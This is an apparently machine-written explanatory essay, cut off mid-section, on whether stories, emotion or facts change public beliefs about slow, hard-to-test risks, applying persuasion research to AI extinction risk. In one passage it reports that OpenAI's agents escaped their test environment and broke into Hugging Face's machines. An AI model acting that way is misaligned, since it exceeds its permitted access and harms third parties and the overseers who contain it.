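# Stories, Facts or Events: What Changes Public Beliefs About Slow, Hard-to-Test Risks, and What This Means for AI Risk

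## What makes a risk slow and hard to test, and how persuasion is measured

Researchers in risk communication study how people come to believe that something may harm them, and what they then want done about it. Much of their experimental work concerns health topics such as smoking, vaccines and cancer screening. Others have asked the same questions about climate change and, more recently, about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or that people permanently lose control over the future.

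People who want to warn the public about AI disagree about how to do it. Some favor stories and emotion, some favor evidence and open argument, and others would talk about harms that have already happened and leave future catastrophe for later. The dispute is largely empirical, so experiments can inform it, but most of the relevant experiments are not about AI. How well their results apply to AI depends on what kind of risk AI is and on what the experimenters counted as persuasion.

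### Delay, trials and testimony

A slow, hard-to-test risk is a danger that builds up or arrives over years and that no trial can confirm or rule out beforehand. Any harm comes long after the choices that lead to it, and nobody can let the dangerous event happen many times and count the results. Because personal experience is so little help, most people's beliefs about the risk rest on what scientists, officials, journalists, friends and film-makers tell them.

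A driver who brakes on ice learns about the danger within seconds. When a single experience teaches less, people can still learn from repetition. Suppose a restaurant makes either one diner in ten ill or one in a hundred, and a regular customer does not know which. A hundred meals without illness favour the lower figure by nearly 14,000 to 1. Now suppose two people also disagree by a factor of ten about nuclear war, with one putting the chance at 1% a year and the other at 0.1%. Fifty years without nuclear war have a probability of about 61% on the first view and 95% on the second, so they favour the second by only 1.6 to 1 and leave the two people almost as far apart as they were at the start.

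Nuclear war fits the definition a little awkwardly, since the harm would take hours and only the wait for it takes decades. Climate change is a more obvious case of delay, because carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after people release it. It is also hard to test, because researchers have no unheated Earth to compare with ours. Thermometers have already recorded part of climate change, so that part no longer fits the definition. The damage at temperatures that no human society has lived through remains hard to test.

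Smoking is a slow risk, but it is not hard to test. It kills after decades, and hardly any smoker can feel the risk growing, so smokers also depend on what others tell them. However, millions of people have smoked, and epidemiologists have compared them with the millions who have not. Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from health risks like this one, where doubters can check the data on deaths. That evidence applies to AI only to the extent that the difference in testability does not affect persuasion.

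Two AI risks fit the definition well. One is a gradual loss of human control, in which companies and governments hand over decisions step by step. Each step is convenient at the time, and the loss has no clear date. The other is the danger from a future system much more capable than any that exists now. Nobody can test such a system before it is built. Tests on weaker systems help, but the worry is about what the extra capability adds. Once the system exists, a test that goes badly might itself cause an accident.

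Other AI dangers no longer fit this category because they have already occurred. For example, it was once hypothetical that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) would leave its test environment and break into someone else's machines. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its agents had done this to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such incidents may persuade people. They are evidence about the larger danger of permanently losing control of AI, but a breach neither confirms nor rules out that outcome.

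People rely on whatever accounts they can find of dangers that remain untestable. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture on the interstate near his home, but he turned to *The Terminator* for an idea of machines that kill everybody.

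### Five things a message can change

"Persuasion" covers at least five outcomes:

- **Belief** is what a person takes to be true or likely, such as the probability of a catastrophe.
- **Attitude** is how favourably or unfavourably a person judges something, for instance AI in general or the firms that build it.
- **Policy support** is stated agreement with a particular law or measure.
- **Salience** is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important.
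- **Behaviour** is what the person does: votes, gives money, writes to a legislator. It is the outcome campaigners care about most and the one experimenters measure least, usually settling for a stated intention or a click on a petition.

Support for a policy can change while related beliefs stay about the same. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports the answers of 1,241 US adults from a national panel who were surveyed in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose by 11.8 percentage points, from 49% to 61%. The most closely related belief, that AI would have a negative effect on the country over ten years, went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be sampling error. A campaigner who looked only at that belief would have missed the large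 shift in policy support.

Some poll questions also blur these distinctions. "How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival?" mixes a belief about likelihood with a feeling about the outcome. A person who thinks the chance is 1% and a person who thinks it is 50% can both reasonably answer "very concerned".

### How experimenters measure the change

Researchers usually measure persuasion with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to different messages and compare their survey answers. Usually one group, the control group, reads nothing or something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the message.

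Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, ran a survey experiment for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly warned against stopping US states from regulating AI. They told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centres. They chose the party and position at random. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters preferred candidates who backed liability.

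Random assignment makes comparisons between the positions valid, but it does not make the answers good estimates of how people would vote. Toscano and Stone advise treating reported vote shifts cautiously. A lifelong Democrat can report being "less likely" to vote for a Republican they would never have voted for anyway. A better design would have asked everyone whom they would vote for and included a control group that was told nothing about the candidate's views on AI.

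A cheaper approach is the before-and-after design, in which the same people answer a question, read the message and answer again. However, participants can guess what the researcher is testing. Someone who has just read three pages on AI catastrophe and is then asked the same question again may well raise their estimate because that seems to be the purpose of the study. Others will repeat their first answer to avoid looking fickle. If weeks pass between the two measurements, the news can also affect the answers, which is why Annenberg's figures show that opposition to data centres rose, but not why. Adding a control group that answers twice without reading the message makes it possible to account for the news. It does less to correct for guessing, since only the people who read the message can use it to guess the study's purpose.

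How much a message moved people is its effect size. The plainest version uses percentage points: if 50% of the control group support a law and 54% of the readers do, the effect is 4 points. For answers on a scale, researchers often use d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Others report r, the correlation between which message people saw and how they answered. When the two groups are of equal size, the conversion is

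d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

An effect of r = .10, a typical size for a modest effect, gives d = 0.20 / √0.99, or about 0.20. If we pick one person at random from the group that saw the stronger message and one from the group that saw the weaker, the first will score higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages were equally good. This assumes that answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The gap between two such people then has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single answer, so the probability is Φ(0.20 / √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.

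The same d can mean a larger or smaller change in percentage points, depending on where opinion starts. It raises agreement from 50% to 58%, but from 10% to only 14%. The meaning of an effect size also depends on what was compared. An r of .10 between a story and a table of statistics means that one was slightly more persuasive than the other. It doesn't measure how much either one changed opinions compared with reading nothing.

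An experimenter needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size (d = 0.20) at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A study with 50 per group will usually miss the effect, and when it does detect it, chance will have inflated the estimate.

Meta-analysis is the usual remedy. Researchers collect all the experiments they can find on one question, convert the results to a common effect size, and average them, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Flaws in the experiments carry over into the average. If journals prefer striking results, null findings go unpublished and the average comes out too high. The average can also hide disagreement between studies. An average r of .10 may mean that every study found about .10, or that half found .30 and the other half found −.10, in which case the useful question is why the two groups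 differ.

### What Americans already think about AI

A message can only change the minds of people who don't already agree with it, and many Americans already worry about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, the Los Angeles Times reported. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

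The concern predates that September's headlines. In the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% had already given that answer in February. Eom, Mackey and colleagues' *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 people conducted in October 2025. In that survey, 48.6% rated the risk AI poses to society at one of the top two points on a five-point scale, but only 24.1% rated the risk to themselves that high.

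Persuasion might still change how likely people think the harm is. In mid-September, Politico asked 2,064 adults about the risk that AI destroys humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Respondents did not have to give a number, so "moderate" might mean 2% or 30%. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing it (33%), although the danger from autonomous agents is the hardest to test. Anyone who wants to change these views will have difficulty relying on the leaders of AI companies, who are among the people best placed to know, because 74% of respondents in the same poll had little or no trust in them.

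The larger gap seems to be in priority. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the autumn's congressional elections, placing it eleventh of sixteen issues and far behind the economy at 84%. Environment and climate policy was close to AI at 41%, but the two parties' supporters differed by 51 points on it, compared with 20 on AI. Lessons from climate campaigns therefore come from an issue on which party loyalty has had much longer to harden.

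People broadly agree on remedies as long as the remedies are vague. Quinnipiac found that 86% favour making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down. A message could raise that share only slightly, because an effect of d = 0.20, which would shift an evenly split question by 8 points, would bring 86% to about 90%. In Annenberg's summer figures, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government has done too little to regulate AI.

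Support for halting AI development depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options two weeks later, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% preferred to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many Americans evidently want AI development to slow down and also want the United States to stay ahead, and they have not decided which they would give up.

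## The case for stories and emotion

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, yet voters rank it far below the economy. People who favour storytelling think this is because most of the public accepts that the danger is real but does not feel it, and people act on the dangers they feel. They doubt that another expert report will change that. They think a story can substitute for the experience that slow, hard-to-test risks seldom provide in time, because it lets readers follow particular people in a particular town as things go wrong in ways nobody has yet lived through.

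The argument depends on the claims that stories change what people believe about the real world and that feelings largely govern how people respond to remote dangers. Psychologists have tested both claims, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI.

### Absorption and identification

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling converge on the story's events. To measure it, they wrote a questionnaire in which readers rate fifteen statements on a seven-point scale (such as whether they could picture the events, whether the story affected them emotionally and whether their mind wandered), for a total score of 15 to 105. Most participants read "Murder at the Mall", a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a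 little girl to death. To check that scores depended on the story and not just on the reader's temperament, Green and Brock also wrote a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes the girl giggle. Among 38 students, the average score was 74 for the murder story and 62 for the clown version.

Absorption could change beliefs in several ways. An absorbed reader disputes the story less, because she is less able to recall facts that contradict it and because stopping to argue would spoil her pleasure. She pictures the events, which makes them feel more like her own memories than like something she read in a report. She also grows attached to the characters, and their beliefs and misfortunes begin to matter to her. If someone later asks how likely such an event is, she remembers the pictures, and people tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind.

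Weighing an argument is different from reading a story, because the reader tests the argument against what else she knows. When Green and Brock asked people to list their thoughts about the murder story, they got remarks such as "Horrifying", which the researchers could not classify as agreement or disagreement.

In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read the story and then answered questions about topics it touched on but did not discuss, such as how often people die by stabbing in Ohio malls and whether institutions should let psychiatric patients out during the day. The half with higher absorption scores rated violence as more common than the other half did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They also favoured tighter restrictions on patients by a similar margin, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later experiment with 274 students, the gaps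 were about 0.3 standard deviations for violence and under 0.2 for patient restrictions.

The weakness of these comparisons is that everyone read the same story and nobody assigned absorption at random, so people who already feared violence may have become more absorbed. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier. Prior beliefs did not significantly predict absorption, but 50 people are too few to rule out a modest link. Their last experiment, with 258 participants and a different story, is better evidence. Some readers received instructions that made absorption harder, and they ended up agreeing less with what the story implied. The instructions may also have changed how carefully people read, but the result shows that the difference in agreement isn't due only to existing differences between readers.

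The most useful result for anyone who wants to write about AI catastrophe is that, in Green and Brock's first experiment, fiction worked about as well as fact. Advocates of storytelling need fiction to work this well because no true story of an AI catastrophe exists. Half the students read the murder story laid out as a newspaper report from the *Akron Beacon Journal*, and the other half read the same text as a short story from a fiction magazine. The two groups were equally absorbed and answered the belief questions in much the same way. About a third of the students could not correctly say afterwards which kind of text they had read, which weakens the test. Among those who could, the fiction readers gave slightly higher estimates of violence.

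Other researchers put more weight on the characters. Identification means imagining oneself as a character and taking on her goals and feelings, whereas a transported viewer may still watch from the outside. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner argued in 2002 that people caught up in a drama and its characters lack both the motive and the spare attention to dispute its message. In 2008 Emily Moyer-Gusé extended the idea to other kinds of resistance, including the belief that bad things happen only to other people and reactance, the urge people feel to reassert their freedom when they notice someone trying to influence their behaviour.

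Moyer-Gusé and Nabi (2010) then tested much of this theory in *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program*. They showed 367 undergraduates either a television drama or a non-narrative programme about the hardships of teenage pregnancy, and questioned them straight afterwards and again two weeks later. Several predictions held up. Viewers who felt a bond with a character, or who saw less of an attempt to persuade them, showed less reactance. Viewers who identified with a character argued back less, and after two weeks they also felt more vulnerable to an unplanned pregnancy, an effect that did not appear straight after viewing.

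However, the more absorbed viewers argued back more, contrary to the theory's prediction. Perhaps a gripping drama gives people more to think about, including objections, or leads them to disagree with the decisions of characters they care about. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi's findings therefore give advocates of storytelling more reason to rely on identification than on absorption. That is a problem for some AI scenarios, whose main characters are companies, governments and models, which are harder to identify with than people. In addition, a student who feels vulnerable to pregnancy can take precautions that evening, while someone who feels vulnerable to a future AI system has no equivalent precaution. A story about AI therefore has to turn a private feeling into a political opinion, and the pregnancy experiment did not test that step.

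### Feelings and remote dangers

The affect heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging how dangerous something is by how it makes one feel. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, did much to establish the idea. A stronger version, "risk as feelings", holds that people's emotions can conflict with their own calculations and often override them.

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used this work to explain why global warming frightened so few people. She argued that people process danger in two ways, a fast, automatic one that turns threats into fear or dread and a slow, analytic one that they have to learn and remember to use. When the two disagree, feeling usually prevails. People with phobias, for example, know that their avoidance is pointless but cannot stop. With global warming, the opposite happens. Working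 through the evidence gives cause for alarm, but most people don't feel alarmed, and people seldom take precautions against things that don't worry them.

Delay is part of the reason, because people think of distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms, and concrete details carry emotion. People think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years as a concept, but a hurricane due tomorrow makes them think of boarding up the windows. Labels matter too. Weber cites evidence that reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports of the same illness under its scientific name.

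People's emotional response also depends on the kind of hazard. Slovic mapped 81 hazards by how much dread they arouse and how new and undetectable they seem. Dread is high for catastrophes that people feel they cannot control, such as nuclear accidents. Gradual warming arouses little dread, because people imagine they could move from Miami to Vancouver. Weber thought that only rapid, catastrophic change like that in the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, or hardship for future generations, could produce a gut reaction. She suggested simulating the concrete future effects of warming on people's homes, or on places they visit and value.

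A sudden AI takeover would presumably rank high on both of Slovic's dimensions, since it would be catastrophic, beyond anyone's control, new, and perhaps invisible until late. It is easier to make frightening than a rise in average temperature. A gradual loss of control is much more like climate change, because it offers no single scene to picture. If Weber is right about why people feel little worry about slow risks, stories could do the most to raise concern about gradual loss of control, although a sudden takeover is easier to make a film about.

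Weber cautioned against frightening people without limit because they have a "finite pool of worry", in which more concern about one danger means less about another. When researchers gave Argentine farmers a forecast of a bad growing season, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. She also described a single action bias, in which worried people tend to take one protective step, feel better, and stop. Farmers who could store grain on the farm were less likely to have irrigation (r = −.52) or crop insurance (r = −.47). Money may explain some of that, since a farmer who has paid for a silo has less left for irrigation. Still, a viewer shaken by a film might similarly sign a petition and consider the matter dealt with.

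### Described disasters and experienced ones

Advocates of storytelling sometimes argue more simply that people give too little weight to a rare danger they have only read about, so they need to feel as if they had experienced it. The best-known experiment on the question found nearly the opposite.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between gambles. Half of them read a description of each gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss, which is like buying insurance against a rare disaster, was chosen by 64%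 of those who read the description but only 28% of those who clicked. Only 25 students per group faced each problem, but the difference was in the same direction in all six problems and averaged 36 percentage points. Students chose as if the rare event were more likely than it was when they had read a description, and less likely when they had learned from experience.

Much of the explanation is that experience is usually a small sample. The typical participant clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. If a button produces a disaster one time in ten, someone who clicks it seven times has about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing one. Across the problems, 78% of participants saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied.

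*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) recounts Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's suggestion that this sampling error explains the result, because people give proper weight to what they have seen but have not seen enough. Barron and Ursino argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters for theories of choice but much less for warnings about AI, because on either account people who have not yet experienced a disaster behave as if it were unlikely.

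Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the difference with childhood vaccination. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, and some hesitate. A doctor knows the same figure but also remembers many vaccinated children who were fine. The doctor's experience is a good guide because it covers so many cases. Daily use of AI reassures people in a similar way, but with much less justification. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has had about a thousand uneventful days, all with systems weaker than the ones that worry people.

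So the case for stories can rest on two narrow points, but not on the idea that descriptions always understate rare dangers. First, ordinary experience of a slow risk is misleadingly calm, so something has to counteract it. Second, descriptions outside the laboratory are seldom as clear as "a 10% chance of losing 32 points". Weber notes that people often ignore small risks described to them, for instance when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. Nobody can give the public an agreed probability of AI catastrophe.

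A story might then work like one vivid draw from the deck. Draws did affect the students in Haifa. When the rare event was a gain, 58% of those who had seen it at least as often as its probability implied chose the gamble that offered it, compared with 23% of those who had seen it less often. But no one in that experiment read a story, so it is still a guess that people count a fictional disaster as a draw. Advocates should also be uneasy that a novelist chooses which outcome to show, whereas the buttons produced disasters at their true rate.

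### Catastrophe on film and in fiction

*The Day After*, a television film broadcast across the United States in 1983, showed ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. It is the standard example of a story that changed how a country thought about a danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about AI's everyday harms instead of leading with extinction, but it still credits *The Day After* and Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* with making their subjects more salient. It does not estimate the size of either effect. The effect of *The Day After* would be hard to measure because the whole country heard about the film at once, leaving few people to serve as a control group.

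They argue that the nuclear film worked because it could draw on memories viewers already had. Viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a story about a danger with no precedent starts at a disadvantage.

An experiment on a different subject points the same way. Green (2004), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, had 152 undergraduates read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Students who found the story more realistic, or who already knew something about its themes, were more absorbed in it. The correlation with perceived realism doesn't show whether realism causes absorption or results from it. But the study suggests that a story works best as a substitute for experience when the reader already has some related experience.

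Studies of climate films and fiction address the question more directly, and they show how much depends on the audience. After *The Day After Tomorrow* came out in 2004, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans and found that those who had seen it were more worried about climate change than those who had not. Because moviegoers choose their films, some of that difference may have existed before they saw it. Jessica Nolan's 2010 study of *An Inconvenient Truth* compared answers given before and after the film. Viewers knew more afterward, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions, but a follow-up a month later found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action. A before-and-after comparison avoids the problem of existing differences between viewers and non-viewers, but it provides little evidence of how the film would affect people who would never choose to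 watch it.

Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues avoided that problem in 2020 by randomly assigning people to read either climate fiction or an unrelated story. The climate stories had small effects on several beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but a month later the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This is the soundest test in the climate research described here of whether fiction changes minds. However, a single short story is very little exposure. Advocates can reply that culture changes beliefs through hundreds of films and novels over decades, which is plausible but nearly impossible to test with random assignment.

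Stories may also have effects their authors did not intend. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, particularly violence. The experiments found no evidence for two common worries about the genre, that it lowers trust in government and makes people doubt they can influence politics. An organisation that commissions a film about AI catastrophe to build support for a licensing law should take the finding on radical action seriously, since a story in which the authorities fail and a few rebels save everyone may teach viewers that such action is justified.

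### Killer robots and menacing pictures

Films about murderous machines have been popular for decades, so AI might seem to be the one slow risk for which we can already see whether stories change public beliefs. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested part of this idea on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters accuse the opponents of drawing on fears from Hollywood films.

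Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and describe the results in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Before asking about the weapons, they also asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen, to bring these to mind. They asked the other half the same question afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition further.

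The films may have turned heavy viewers against the weapons, or people who already dislike the idea of armed robots may simply enjoy films that fit their views. The study cannot tell which, because it did not randomly assign how much science fiction people watched. It randomly assigned only a reminder, which is much weaker than a film. Young and Carpenter can say with some confidence that public opposition to autonomous weapons does not depend on scary language. When they asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

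Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures instead. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three further texts or none, and to see one of three sets of images or none. One text said that AI could solve many of the world's problems, another that it "could spell the end of humanity", and the third combined the two. The images showed virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly-looking robots, or film villains (a Terminator, the logo of its master Skynet, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films). Participants then said how far they supported developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 to 4.

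The pictures alone had no significant effect. The texts had a small effect (d = 0.17). People who read the hopeful sentence scored 2.59 and people who read the frightening one scored 2.41, though neither group differed significantly from the control group, which scored 2.50. Combinations of text and pictures did matter. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read about the end of humanity and saw the film villains, and highest (2.70) among those who read about progress and saw the virtual assistants.

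That gap of 0.48 overstates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, each with about 120 people. If neither text nor pictures made any difference, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between those extremes. The test of the combinations as a whole was statistically significant, so there was probably some real effect. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure what to make of a Terminator on its own could interpret it when it appeared with a sentence that had the same meaning. That fits the view that emotion needs a claim to attach to. But the study is a weak test of storytelling, because a still photograph of a robot has no plot and nobody to identify with.

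More ambitious AI stories have appeared since. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows an AI race over several years and has two endings, one of which is human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from the same year, mixes argument with parables and an extended fictional scenario. Both got a great deal of attention, and documentaries about AI followed in 2026. No published experiment appears to have measured how any of these works affected the beliefs of the people who read or watched them. Sales and press coverage measure reach, and testimonials come from people who chose the book and liked it enough to write about it.

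Trippenbach and colleagues are sceptical about *AI 2027* in particular. They argue that people are bad at imagining exponential growth, so a scenario built on it feels unrealistic and readers dismiss it. They also think that familiar films help audiences picture a loss of control but lead them to associate the whole subject with superhero villains. Both suggestions are plausible, and Green's finding about realism and absorption is consistent with the first, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure how readers of *AI 2027* reacted.

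A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, a plain summary of its claims without the characters and scenes, or an equally gripping story about something else. A month later, they could ask everyone how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Comparing readers of *AI 2027* with readers of the unrelated story would show whether the scenario changed beliefs, and comparing them with readers of the summary would show whether the storytelling contributed.

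## The case for facts and argument

People who favour facts and argument would expect a plain summary of *AI 2027* to change beliefs roughly as much as the scenario itself, and for longer. A factual argument states its conclusion and gives reasons and evidence for it, so a reader who accepts it knows why she does and can defend her view when a friend disagrees. Someone frightened by a film may have no such reasons to give. This matters for a slow, hard-to-test risk because people may have to hold the belief for years before anything happens that could confirm it.

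Much of the case for facts consists of evidence that people listen to reasons, which critics usually deny, especially about political partisans.

### Two routes to persuasion

By the 1970s, psychologists had run many persuasion experiments but could agree on little. Attributing a message to an expert, for example, sometimes increased agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, argued that such results conflict because people change their attitudes in two ways. On the central route, a person judges the merits of the arguments, using what she already knows. On the peripheral route, she saves effort by relying on a cue such as the speaker's expertise or good looks.

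Petty and Cacioppo call thinking about the arguments "elaboration." How much a person elaborates depends on whether she wants to and is able to. They imagine a Treasury secretary who proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out what she would owe under the new rules. Another supports the plan because he trusts the secretary, or rejects it because he dislikes all tax increases.

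Advocates of argument rely on the last of the model's seven postulates, that attitudes people reach mainly by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing messages. The proposed reason is that people who think a message through connect it to their other beliefs.

People may not think carefully about arguments on AI risk. They think harder about what affects them personally, and the University of Wisconsin survey found that Americans see less risk from AI to themselves than to society. They also need enough background to follow the argument, which for AI catastrophe usually means some idea of how companies train models. Careful thought can also lead people to reject the arguments. A reader who finds them weak will mostly come up with objections, and on Petty and Cacioppo's account her rejection will be as durable as agreement would have been.

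### Facts that people dislike

A more pessimistic theory is that people interpret evidence in ways that protect what they already think, which political scientists call motivated reasoning. In its strongest form, the theory is that seeing evidence against their view makes people hold it more firmly, an effect known as backlash. If backlash were common, a well-argued report on AI risk would make the sceptics it was meant to convince more sceptical.

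Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a long series of randomised experiments that supporters and opponents of a policy, though they start far apart, usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts when they read the same information. The shifts are small. Coppock's 2021 draft of the book puts the typical effect of an opinion article or a video advertisement at about five percentage points, with a third to a half of it left after ten days. He also cites Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty factual corrections and found none that backfired.

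His opening example is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. They randomly chose some people to read a 1,000-word *Wall Street Journal* article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. Among 860 people from an online labour market, Republicans who read it moved 1.13 points towards the flat tax on a seven-point scale, and Democrats moved 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, Republicans moved 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29, though the estimate for Democrats is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

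Neither party's respondents moved away from the article's position, which is the result Coppock cares about. But Republicans in the online sample moved about twice as far toward it as Democrats did. Because they had also liked the idea more to begin with, the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points. "Parallel" accurately describes the direction of the changes but overstates how similar they were in size.

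Coppock limits his claim to facts and arguments. He excludes group cues, signals about which party or group supports a position, because these can push people in opposite directions. This exclusion matters for AI, which is still a less partisan issue than climate change. Facts about AI can therefore reach most people without party cues, but that would change if party leaders took opposing sides.

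### Explaining the mechanism

Some facts may persuade better than others. Ranney and Clark (2016) argue in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* that the most useful thing to tell people about global warming is how it works. Sunlight reaches the Earth mostly as visible light, and the Earth emits the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy leaves more slowly and the planet warms.

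Hardly anyone knows the mechanism behind global warming. Ranney and Clark questioned 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego. Although 80% accepted that global warming was happening, none correctly described the difference between the light that reaches Earth and the light that leaves it. Most of those who accepted it presumably did so because of who had told them. Ranney and Clark think such a belief is fragile, because when two people who trust different authorities disagree, neither has a reason to give way. Explaining the mechanism can resolve the disagreement, since a doubter then has to say which step is wrong.

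Researchers wrote a 400-word explanation of global warming and tested it on several groups, measuring knowledge and acceptance before and after. Among 80 Berkeley students who took part online, the average knowledge score rose from 3.8 to 6.5 on a scale of 0 to 9 and was still 6.3 about four days later. Their acceptance of global warming rose much less, from 6.20 to 6.54 on a similar scale, and then fell to 6.44. In a more varied online sample of 38 adults, acceptance rose from 6.3 to 6.6, and among the 28 who returned five or six days later it had not fallen back. Conservatives gained about as much as liberals (r = −.03), but with only 38 people, the true correlation between politics and gain could plausibly be anywhere from about −.35 to .29.

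Statistics also worked. Another 38 adults guessed seven climate statistics and then learned the true values, and their acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8. In a high school, students received 45 minutes of teaching on the mechanism along with six key statistics. After 34 days, they remembered more than twice as much of the mechanism as students whose statistics were about other subjects.

These studies are small, many of the participants were students, and most of the comparisons are before-and-after. Ranney and Clark twice included a group that skipped the first round of questions, and found little sign that answering those questions had produced the change. So the effect on acceptance is probably real, but it is a third of a point on a nine-point scale, and most participants already agreed. When Ranney and Clark showed misleading statistics to 104 students, acceptance fell.

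Campaigners on AI could imitate the approach by explaining, for example, that engineers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and can't fully inspect what it has learned. These facts are settled, but few people know them. The later steps in the argument are harder to test. A chemist can check in a laboratory that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, but the claim that a much more capable system would seek power is a prediction about something nobody has built. Some experts already dispute that claim, so a doubter asked which step is wrong can point to it.

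### Conversations with AI systems

The newest evidence that facts can change beliefs comes from experiments in which an AI tries to persuade people. An AI model can provide information on nearly any subject and keep answering objections, so researchers can test what happens when people get much more, and more relevant, information than a leaflet or a canvasser could give them.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied people who believe conspiracy theories, a group known for resisting evidence. Many psychologists think people hold these beliefs because they meet an emotional need. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to change them had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and rated their belief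 from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic.

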